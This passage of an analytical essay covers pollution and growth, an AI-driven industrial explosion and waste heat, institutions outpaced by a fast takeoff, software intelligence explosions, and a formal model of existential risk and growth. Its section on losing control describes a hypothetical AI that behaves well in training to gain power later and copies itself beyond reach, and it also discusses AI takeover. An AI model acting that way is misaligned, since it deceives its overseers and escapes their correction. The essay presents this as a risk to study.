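A more hopeful view of growth is that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises, then falls as its people grow richer and can afford to clean up. Economists call this pattern the environmental Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed a similar curve for inequality. If the pattern held generally, global pollution would peak sooner in a takeoff.

Some pollutants get worse and then improve as incomes rise. Grossman and Krueger (1995), in *Economic Growth and the Environment*, found this pattern in most of their measures of city air, sewage in rivers and heavy metals, with improvement usually starting before income reached 8,000 dollars per person in 1985 prices. Shafik and Bandyopadhyay (1992), in *Economic Growth and Environmental Quality*, found the same pattern for sulphur dioxide and airborne particles, but municipal waste and carbon dioxide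 per person kept rising with income.

The difference has a political explanation. Sulphur and soot make people who live near the chimney ill, so a government that orders filters helps its own voters. Carbon dioxide spreads around the world, and most of the benefit of cutting it goes to foreigners and people not yet born. A rich country can also lower its emissions figures by importing goods from places that burn more coal.

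Since those studies, several rich countries have cut their carbon dioxide emissions. Evans (2026), in an analysis for the website Carbon Brief, reports the IEA's finding that global emissions might have peaked in 2025, five years before the peak that Yakovenko forecast. Even after a peak, carbon dioxide would keep accumulating in the air, so lower emissions only slow the warming until they fall close to zero. Sulphur, by contrast, washes out of the air within days or weeks, so lower emissions quickly mean cleaner air.

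Economic growth does not by itself produce clean-air laws, and a takeoff would make delays in passing them more harmful. Suppose a law takes ten years to agree on and enforce. At 2 percent annual growth, output rises by 22 percent in that time. At 30 percent, Davidson's threshold for explosive growth, output multiplies by almost 14, and emissions per unit of output would have to fall by 93 percent just to keep total emissions from rising. Some economists have since extended the Kuznets argument from pollution to threats to human survival, where waiting for the peak to pass would be far more dangerous.

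### The industrial explosion and its heat

The estimates so far describe an economy in which people still do most physical work. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI and robots could take over that work in three stages. First, AI tells human workers what to build and how. Then robots replace the workers and also build more robots, so one automated factory can produce another. Finally, nanotechnology assembles products from very small parts. Davidson and Hadshar expect this process to begin after an intelligence explosion and to run more slowly, because factories take longer to copy than software. They still think the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days. They label the paper a rough research note.

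In an interview with Fin Moorhouse for Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the physicist Damon Binder gives a slower estimate. He estimates that if labour were free, the machinery of an economy would take roughly a year to reproduce itself, even with conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. He bases this on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. A reader who reposted the interview on the EA Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is.

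The environmental argument is strongest for an explosion of this kind, because it would supply labour and equipment as well as ideas. Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026) reports a forecast by the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, that the world will add about 12,000 gigawatts of generating capacity in the next decade, or 1,200 a year on average. If factories started at that rate and doubled their output every year, they would add the same capacity in under four years. They could then build machines that remove carbon dioxide.

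But the same factories would use energy, and nearly all energy that people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that if energy use on an Earth-like planet keeps growing by about 1 percent a year, the heat makes the planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of the growth. This limit applies to clean sources such as nuclear power and starlight as well as to fossil fuels.

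The heat released by human energy use is negligible today. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere traps about 3.7 watts per square metre. To add as much heat, energy use would have to grow 94-fold, or double 6.6 times. After 12.6 doublings, people would use as much energy as the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

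| Growth in energy use | Time until waste heat matches a doubling of carbon dioxide | Time until energy use equals absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent a year | 457 years | 876 years |
| Doubling every year | 6.6 years | 12.6 years |
| Doubling every week | 46 days | 88 days |

Solar panels on the ground would add less heat at first, because much of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway. But growth at these rates would soon require more sunlight than the Earth receives. The table also assumes that energy use grows as quickly as industry. More efficient machines would delay the limit, and factories in space would release their heat elsewhere. Material shortages might also stop weekly doubling long before the heat did. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss natural resources as a limit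 on such growth.

At ordinary growth rates, waste heat is a problem for the distant future. An industrial explosion could make it a problem within a single government's term, and cutting carbon dioxide would not reduce the heat at its source. The economy would have to stop increasing its energy use on Earth, which is the kind of political decision *The Limits to Growth* called for. Binder argues that competition would make such restraint unstable, because a country that held back would fall behind one that did not.

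### Invention or deployment

The evidence suggests that over the next decade the world will be held back more by a lack of deployment than by the lack of inventions that the rescue argument assumes. Infobae reports that more than 2,500 gigawatts of generation, storage and large consumers are waiting for a grid connection. The IEA estimates that annual spending on grids must rise by about half from the current 400 billion dollars to meet demand in 2030. A better solar cell would not shorten the queue, and AI lengthens it because data centres also need connections. Asianet Newsable reports that planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can currently support.

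The IEA's scenarios show how much future warming depends on government policy. Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) reports that policies already in force lead to about 2.9°C of warming by 2100, and that also carrying out the policies governments have announced would lower this to about 2.5°C. In a scenario that reaches net zero emissions by 2050, warming peaks at about 1.7°C and then falls below 1.5°C.

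A crisis in 2026 tested what speeds up deployment. Conflict disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for Gulf oil, and many countries began to treat electrification as a matter of national security. Birol told Evans that the crisis was "turbocharging" the shift to electrification. The equipment had not changed, but governments and buyers wanted it more. Even so, the IEA's main scenarios changed little from the previous year, and the United Nations climate talks that November failed to adopt an electrification target.

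Invention matters more later on. Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed for net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. AI could speed up the research that brings these to market and makes them cheaper. This could indirectly weaken political obstacles, because cheap technologies need less political support than expensive ones, which is partly why solar power spread. Somebody would still have to build the first plants and learn from running them.

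AI can also help with some of the delays by finding spare capacity in existing power lines, which postpones the need for new ones. But an IEA survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to using AI, and that fragmented data and security concerns were also barriers. Systemiq, the consultancy that worked on the study by Stern and colleagues, warned that commercial incentives to use AI for such purposes may be weak without public policy.

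Robots could put up a power line in weeks, but landowners would still have to agree to it, and a court might still have to hear their objections. A government could build faster by ignoring the landowners' objections. Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. A state that can build without asking permission could deploy clean energy quickly, but it could build anything else just as quickly, including weapons.

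## How a fast takeoff could outrun institutions

Courts, elections and planning rules slow the development of weapons as well as the building of power lines. In a fast takeoff, they would probably keep operating at close to their present speed while research and industry outpaced them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think AI is likely to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and they ask which decisions people would then have to make in too little time.

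"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates a fast takeoff by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. In this timeline, the Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

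If everything sped up tenfold, history would take the same course, because leaders such as Kennedy would also think ten times faster. The danger comes from whatever doesn't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest a second comparison, in which technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### Old calendars

If technology advanced at ten times the usual pace, a four-year term of office would span 40 years' worth of technical change at the old rate. A law that took three years to pass would take effect after 30 years' worth of change.

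Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI is already advancing faster than governments are responding. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of a country of geniuses. He thinks even the early steps governments are now taking are at least a year behind the technology.

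Amodei also describes a problem with legislating earlier. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law could easily have imposed pointless duties and missed the real dangers. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy, because people following a fixed list of requirements can end up putting nearly all their effort into things that hardly matter. A company can rewrite such a list much more easily than a legislature can amend a law. Anthropic therefore began by supporting laws that make developers disclose their tests. It now wants mandatory testing by outsiders and a government power to block models that fail. Amodei is an interested party because these rules would apply to Anthropic, though they would also restrict its products.

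Slow institutions can also delay the benefits. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European approval system, and Amodei expects AI to flood that system with candidates. He proposes that regulators decide now what evidence they would need before accepting a computer simulation in place of an animal test or part of a clinical trial. Without such reforms, the dangers of a takeoff could arrive before its cures, because terrorists could make a pathogen while new medicines were still awaiting approval.

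### Weapons before defences

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) extends this fear to technology in general. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons require materials that are hard to make, so few people can build them. If anyone could have built one from household materials, cities might not have survived the discovery.

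Bostrom argues that some technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation if three conditions hold: states cannot reliably prevent crimes, no authority can solve global coordination problems, and some people are willing to cause mass destruction. He considers much stronger policing and global governance as remedies, though both would give somebody enormous power.

A fast takeoff would bring new technologies sooner, including dangerous ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse list engineered pathogens that spread faster than natural ones and resist treatment, and insect-sized armed drones, small enough that one for every person on Earth would fit in a large aircraft hangar. An industrial explosion could also multiply nuclear arsenals. There are defences against some of these weapons. For example, governments could stockpile protective equipment and monitor for new pathogens, and ultraviolet lamps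 could disinfect indoor air, though someone would have to pay for the lamps and install them.

A made-up example shows why the speed of installation matters. Let five dangerous inventions arrive in a century, one every 20 years, and let each defence take five years to install. The world then spends 25 years exposed to an undefended danger. If the inventions instead arrive every two years while installation still takes five, there are three possibilities:

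- Governments install all the defences in parallel. The exposure still adds up to 25 years, counting each danger separately, but two or three dangers are often undefended at the same time.
- Governments can install only one defence at a time. The fifth invention appears in year 8 and has no defence until year 25, and the total exposure rises to 55 years.
- AI and robots cut installation to six months. The exposure falls to two and a half years.

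The hope that a takeoff would shorten the dangerous period depends on the last case. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to significantly raise the annual risk of global catastrophe for many years, but they also want governments to speed up technologies that favour defence.

### Deterrence, power and work

Nuclear deterrence works because a country that strikes first expects retaliation. An effective missile defence would remove that threat. A rival that saw the defence coming might attack before it was finished, and the faster the work went, the less time there would be to negotiate. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a leading power might go to war simply because another country was about to overtake it. But a missile defence would need factories, radars and interceptors as well as a design, so this danger depends more on an industrial explosion than on advances in software.

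Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, but an army of drones trained to obey one person would not refuse. Amodei shares this worry and thinks neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with such power alone. He proposes that courts and legislatures oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps with a judge able to switch them off, and that governments ban their domestic use. A fast takeoff increases the danger because it makes small leads large. If progress runs at ten times the normal pace, a laboratory one year ahead of its rivals has what used to be a ten-year lead.

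Job losses would affect many more people than a coup. If machines can do almost all work, most income goes to the owners of capital and land, and other people can no longer gain wealth or influence by working hard. Amodei thinks the job losses could last, because AI can substitute for human thinking more broadly than earlier machines could. He suggests insurance that makes up the difference in wages for workers who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for keeping staff and, if demand for labour falls permanently, long-term income support. Rapid growth should make these measures affordable, but legislatures would still have to approve them.

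Some of the disagreement about jobs is about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down arguments about AI risk from the Lex Fridman podcast. They found that Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. The two men differ on whether the labour market will correct itself without policy, which evidence could settle, and on whether a transition that benefits people on average still calls for government action, which evidence alone could not settle.

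### Losing control of AI

Developers currently rely on people to notice when a model behaves badly, then train it to behave differently. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this method to fail once AI systems do things their human checkers cannot understand. A system with goals of its own could behave well in training because it expected to gain power later, and by the time anyone found out, it might have copied itself elsewhere. If the time needed to develop each generation of AI fell from two years to two months, researchers would have that much less time to study one generation's faults before facing the next, and they might have to rely on AI systems whose own trustworthiness is in doubt.

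People could also give up control voluntarily. A ministry that lets AI draft its decisions may work faster than one that doesn't, and a company that does the same may win more customers. Each step could be sensible on its own, but together they could leave people with little influence over governments or the economy. Competition puts those who refuse at a disadvantage, and it may also favor whichever developer spends least on safety.

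### What can wait for better AI

One could argue that only the control problem needs attention now, because if people lose control of superintelligent AI, no other preparation will matter, and if they keep control, they can ask the AI to solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, searching for drug candidates by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it far better. They also think nanotechnology and techniques for reshaping people's preferences will probably come late enough that most preparation for them can wait, though they would like a few experts to follow both.

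Other problems may arrive before an AI that can solve them. A politician or company leader could use AI of intermediate ability to seize power, and would then control the better systems that came later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this risk to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because a takeover is easier with help from willing people who already hold some power.

Some opportunities also disappear early. Governments are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and the last major agreement on outer space has stayed nearly unchanged for almost 60 years. Officials and company heads usually serve for years, so the people in charge at the start of a takeoff may still be in charge at the end. In those cases it is useful to choose responsible leaders and sensible rules beforehand, and to make sure civil servants are allowed to use advanced AI when they need its advice.

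One of these opportunities exists only before anyone knows which country will lead. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that each country might then prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of having everything. The expected share is the same, but the guarantee avoids an 80 percent chance of ending up with nothing. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share, and it could break its promise if nobody was strong enough to enforce it. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that credible commitments of this kind are very hard to make. They hope AI could help verify them, in which case part of the solution would have to wait for AI.

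### When AI research accelerates itself

How much time institutions have to respond depends partly on whether advances in AI keep speeding up AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines whether software improvements alone could cause this. AI systems that did all AI research could improve algorithms, training methods and data without waiting for new chips, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

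Whether progress accelerates depends on r, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research done so far doubles. Assume that software twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips. With r = 2, each software doubling requires the research total to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41. Each doubling therefore takes 1.41 times as much new research as the one before. But the AI workforce is now twice as productive, so the time needed is 1.41/2 = 0.71 times as long. With r = 0.5, the total has to quadruple for each software doubling. Four times the work at twice the speed takes twice as long. In general, each doubling takes

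2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table assumes, for illustration, that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
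| 0.5 | twice as long | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings multiply software quality by about a thousand. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below. At r = 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into about three and a half years, which is another finite-time singularity.

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared how quickly software has improved with how quickly the number of human researchers has grown. They found that software had probably improved faster, which implies an r above 1. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also multiply the exponent in the formula by a factor that allows for researchers duplicating one another's work and for the limited supply of computing power. If that factor were one half, r = 2 would shorten each doubling to only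 0.84 times the length of the previous one.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation starts with a jump in the rate of software progress, because a company speeds up immediately when it replaces its researchers with a much larger and faster AI workforce. The median jump is to eight times the recent rate. Progress then speeds up or slows down according to r, but it eventually slows either way as software approaches its physical limits. They give a probability of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20 percent that more than ten years of progress would. Three years is roughly the time from GPT-2, which wrote mostly meaningless text, to the first ChatGPT. Davidson and Houlden say nobody should trust the exact numbers.

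### Bottlenecks

Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and a million AI researchers cannot all run large experiments if the number of chips stays the same. Training a new model can also take months. Forethought's report argues that more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power needed for both experiments and training runs, so both could keep getting faster. This is plausible for experiments that work at small scale, but some ideas can be shown to work only in very large models.

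Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes that more thinking can partly make up for scarce experiments, no matter how far the process goes. If it cannot, most of the additional researchers would be waiting for experimental results. Davidson and Houlden report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. The simulation also assumes that nobody stops to understand the new systems, check their safety or assess the legal risk. Companies can stop, and some paused training in 2026, so reaching the simulated speed depends partly on companies choosing not to pause.

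A century of progress in a decade doesn't require r to exceed 1. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, it requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold in ten years, or nearly double each year. Their conservative scenario assumes that there is no software feedback loop and that training runs have stopped growing. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year once it has matched human effort, because computing power for running the models and the efficiency of algorithms both keep improving. That would be a ten-millionfold increase in a decade, so a century of progress could still fit into those ten years even if physical experiments slowed research considerably.

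Their argument is weaker on which fields would advance. They average progress across fields, so very rapid advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for none in medicine. Such a decade would bring fewer cures than 1925 to 2025 did, and its main dangers would come from software, hacking and surveillance rather than new physical weapons.

### Why a gradual takeoff seems safer

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a widely used definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He thought a slow takeoff was much more likely than a sudden leap, because he expected people to build and use fairly powerful AI before anyone built extremely powerful AI.

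A gradual takeoff gives people time to learn from the failures of weaker systems. Governments can see the change in ordinary statistics, and several developers are likely to have similar systems, which makes it harder for one to dominate the rest. Thorstad notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Bostrom acknowledges that a slower emergence of superintelligence gives competitors more time to catch up and people more time to learn and react.

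Much of the wider dispute is about whether people can correct AI failures as they appear. Koçak and colleagues compared the views of the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy and found that both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects gradual development in which people invent countermeasures as problems appear, much as they did with spam. Yampolskiy thinks there is no second chance after an existential failure. A gradual takeoff supports LeCun's view only if the early failures are small enough to survive and similar enough to later ones for people to learn the right lessons.

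Even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than any growth the world economy has seen, since doubling output in four years means growing 19 percent a year. The doubling would fit into one presidential term. Christiano also stressed that a slow takeoff means more change early on, because AI would transform the economy first. Institutions would have more warning, but also more to deal with before AI becomes superhuman.

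MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if AI advances gradually, in modest steps, people may never agree that something serious has begun. They suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger, such as AI automating half the work of machine-learning researchers. They also suggest that an earlier start could make the later stages more manageable, because if companies find the easy improvements in algorithms now, fewer will be left for automated researchers to exploit all at once. But an earlier start also brings the first dangers forward, and it helps only if people use the extra years of warning to prepare.

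### The case against explosive growth

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen at all. He is arguing against a strong claim, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In one model of Bostrom's, the intelligence of an AI doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt growth of this kind:

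- Such a claim is so far outside ordinary experience that it needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- One bottleneck can hold up everything. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole runs only ten times faster.
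- Energy, money and the laws of physics set limits, as they have for computer chips.
- Enormous increases in computing power have brought much smaller gains in ability. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power produced at best steady, linear improvement.

Evidence that ideas get harder to find is a weaker argument against self-acceleration than it first appears, because r already includes this effect. Thorstad cites a study of computer chips, in which research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. To keep chips improving at the same rate, companies had to increase research effort by the same factor, which is about 4.2 doublings. Over the same period, chip capacity doubled every two years, or about 21 times. Dividing 21 by 4.2 gives an r of roughly 5, well above the threshold, even though ideas were becoming much harder to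 find. This does not show that chip research could have exploded, because a chip company cannot turn better chips into more chip designers as directly as an AI company could turn better AI into more AI researchers.

Thorstad's point about evidence from a limited period is harder to answer. A high r in the past does not show that r will stay high while AI improves by many orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden agree that r must eventually fall, and their estimate of how far away the limits are involves a lot of guesswork.

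Thorstad also challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that keeps growing exponentially. MacAskill and Moorhouse point to one candidate, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. In 2025 this length was doubling about every seven months. METR, which measures it, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), though its tasks are now too short to measure the best models reliably. This partly meets the challenge, but completing longer software tasks is not the same as general intelligence, and spending on computing power has also grown exponentially.

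If Thorstad is right, people should have less confidence that AI will soon end pollution, poverty and ageing, or make it possible to upload a human mind. Plans to redistribute enormous AI profits would still matter but be less urgent. It would also be harder for a more slowly improving AI to overpower everyone else, and anyone predicting human extinction would have to explain in more detail how it could happen. Thorstad adds that safety research designed for today's systems might be useless for very different ones decades from now.

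MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that preparing does little harm if the explosion never comes and is invaluable if it does. That is true of training civil servants to use AI, but less true of slowing a useful technology. Their argument also doesn't require AI to become vastly more intelligent than people, which is the claim Thorstad attacks. A less capable AI could still speed up research enough to overload a legislature. Thorstad explicitly sets aside weaker economic claims, which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

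### Early measurements

AI companies now report that their systems do a large share of their research. Amodei writes that AI models produce most of the code at major AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index in which Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision. The figure was less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

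Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks shows that these results are compatible. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest as before, a project would take 74 percent of its former time, and the pace would rise by about 35 percent. To double the pace this way, AI would have to remove half of the time. The calculation leaves out experiments that people would never have had time to attempt, so the true effect could be larger. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is more worrying for slow institutions, because a share growing that quickly could pass one half before a legislature had finished debating the issue.

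In an August 2026 update of their research at Stanford, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found no widespread displacement of workers, but employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. A gap confined to young workers could mean that companies are hiring fewer beginners while keeping experienced staff. Total employment would then change slowly even if AI had already changed what employers want. Wage insurance would do little for young people who have never been hired, because they have no previous wage to insure.

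## The growth model in which speed lowers total risk

A fast takeoff would give institutions less time to respond, but it would also shorten the time in which existing dangers could do harm. *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, compares these effects in a formal model. It argues that speeding up technology as a whole usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft of the same title presented an earlier model in which risk also rises and then falls as the world grows richer.

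The model first assumes that danger depends only on the level of technology. It then adds a government that can buy safety, and finally allows the speed of progress to be dangerous in itself.

### Less time at each level of technology

Let A be the level of technology, including dangerous abilities, such as engineering pathogens, and protective ones, such as making vaccines. Each level has a hazard rate, δ(A). Suppose the world has to pass through a range of technology levels where the hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year. If this takes 50 years, the cumulative hazard is 50 × 0.002 = 0.1, and the probability of catastrophe is about 9.5 percent. Doubling the speed of progress reduces the time to 25 years and the probability to about 4.9 percent.

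The same reasoning works when the hazard varies from level to level. Write Ȧ for the speed of progress, meaning the amount of technology the world adds per year. The time it takes to cross a small step dA is then dA/Ȧ. Multiplying this time by the hazard and adding up all the steps gives the cumulative hazard:

H = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA.

Because speed is in the denominator, moving faster through any stretch of technological development reduces the risk from that stretch. The annual hazard may rise during an acceleration, because people reach dangerous technology sooner, but they also move past it sooner. This holds only if the world keeps its gains. If a boom is followed by a slump back to the old path, the world spends some time at a more advanced level and then still goes through everything it would have gone through without the boom. Such a boom adds risk if the more advanced level is more dangerous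 than the one the world left.

In this model, if technology stops advancing while any hazard remains, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37 percent, and the chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than 1 in 20,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual danger may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other hazards of the past century again. If such disasters kept recurring, one of the repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

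Lasting survival therefore requires the hazard to fall towards zero, and to fall quickly enough. A hazard that starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves every 50 years adds up to only 0.072, or a 7 percent chance of catastrophe. A hazard that falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed, also approaches zero, but its sum is infinite. (The model leaves out natural disasters such as asteroid strikes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that puts the hazard from these below one in 870,000 a year.)

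The paper's central result is that acceleration reduces the cumulative hazard if that hazard is finite. If the cumulative hazard is infinite, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so acceleration cannot make it more likely. Someone who cares only about whether a catastrophe ever happens therefore has no reason to prefer slower progress.

Most people also care about when a catastrophe happens. Suppose the world could stop at a technology level where the hazard is 0.01 percent a year, or move on to one where it stays at 0.1 percent forever. Catastrophe is eventually certain either way, but the average wait is 10,000 years if the world stops and 1,000 if it moves on. In slides for an economics conference, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology.

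A commenter on the forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggested that stagnation might be better if the hazard is low today and the peak ahead is very high. To use invented numbers, if crossing the peak carries a cumulative hazard of 1 (a 63 percent chance of catastrophe) and the world is perfectly safe afterwards, a world that stagnates at a hazard of 0.01 percent a year would take 10,000 years to accumulate the same risk. Crossing the peak would then improve the odds of survival only over periods longer than 10,000 years.

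### Why richer societies might buy more safety

Nothing so far explains why the hazard should ever fall. If technology has raised it until now, anyone who speeds up progress is acting on what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse. They therefore add a planner, an imagined government that chooses policy for the whole world. Technology makes it possible to consume an amount A. The planner lets people keep a share x of this and gives up the rest for safety, for instance by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

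δ = δ̄A^α x^β.

The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale. The exponent α measures how much more dangerous advanced technology is when policy stays the same, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is positive, so technology always raises the hazard unless policy responds. They also assume that β is greater than α, and that β is greater than 1, which means each further sacrifice helps less than the last.

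The simulation uses α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles while x stays the same, the hazard doubles. If society instead keeps its consumption at the old level and spends all the additional output on safety, x halves and the hazard becomes 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5 times what it was. Society can always reduce the hazard this way if β is greater than α, as the model assumes. This is a strong assumption, because it means that a rich enough society can always offset the dangers its technology creates by spending more on safety.

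Whether the planner does so depends on how much people value consumption compared with staying alive. In a poor society, more output means more food and shelter, with little to spare for preventing a remote catastrophe. As people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them, and they have a better life to lose. In his popular account, *Securing posterity* in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner points out that people now sacrifice much more to prevent deaths than they did a hundred years ago.

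Economists describe this with a number γ, which measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value. A further unit of consumption is worth C^(−γ) to someone who already consumes C. If γ is 1.5, someone whose consumption quadruples values a further unit one-eighth as much as before.

At first the planner makes no sacrifices, and the hazard rises with technology. Eventually a small sacrifice becomes worthwhile. From then on, x falls fast enough to lower the hazard even though technology keeps advancing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve for pollution.

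The hazard falls fast enough to allow lasting survival only if γ is greater than 1. If γ is less than 1, people value extra consumption so highly that the hazard settles at a constant level above zero. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow. Trammell and Aschenbrenner focus on values above 1 because these match published estimates of how people behave.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, γ is 1.5 and technology improves by 2 percent a year. It starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard is now about 0.1 percent a year and peaks around 2049, and the probability of surviving from now on is about 65 percent. The peak date and the survival probability are not forecasts, because they chose some of the settings to make the curve easy to see.

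The hazard declines slowly after its peak. In the long run it falls by 0.4 percent a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. More than nine-tenths of the remaining risk in the simulation comes after 2049. The planner eventually spends nearly everything on safety, but consumption still grows by 0.8 percent a year because technology improves faster than the share left for consumption shrinks.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then suppose that technology suddenly jumps ahead by ten years of progress. The world skips the risk of those ten years, which raises the probability of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. A longer acceleration would also help indirectly, because a planner who expects a richer future has more to protect and so adopts stricter policies straight away.

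Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that faster growth helps in their model largely because it brings severe regulation sooner, so their results don't support keeping AI lightly regulated. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) starts from the same idea, that wealthier societies "pivot to safety", but concludes that safety should take priority over faster growth, all else being equal.

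### When progress itself is dangerous

The model so far includes only the danger from having a technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add the danger from developing it (step risk, which they call transition risk) by multiplying the hazard by Ȧ^ζ, where ζ measures how strongly the danger depends on speed. If progress becomes twice as fast, the annual hazard is 2^ζ times as high but lasts half as long, so the cumulative hazard is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1).

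If ζ is 1, speed doesn't affect the total risk, provided policy doesn't change. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2019 draft, a commenter explained this with Bostrom's urn of inventions, in which drawing the balls faster brings the black ball sooner but doesn't make it any more likely. The economist Charles Jones makes the same assumption in his models of dangerous technology. Going faster lowers the total risk if ζ is less than 1 and raises it if ζ is greater than 1. A value above 1 is plausible when the same few people have to oversee every experiment, because they will miss more if many experiments happen at once.

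If step risk is the only danger, stopping is safest because the world never takes the later steps. If there is also state risk, stopping makes an eventual catastrophe certain. With both kinds of risk, the safest speed may therefore be somewhere between stopping and going as fast as possible.

A simple formula with invented numbers shows how this works. Let g be the growth rate of technology, and let the cumulative hazard of crossing a certain stretch be

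H = a/g + bg.

The term a/g is the state risk, which falls as growth speeds up because the crossing takes less time. The term bg is the step risk, which rises with speed, as it would if ζ were 2. The total is lowest at g = √(a/b). The table uses a = 0.002 and b = 2, so the state hazard is 0.2 percent a year. At 2 percent growth, the crossing takes 50 years, as in the earlier example.

| Growth rate | State risk | Step risk | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
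|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.140 | 13% |
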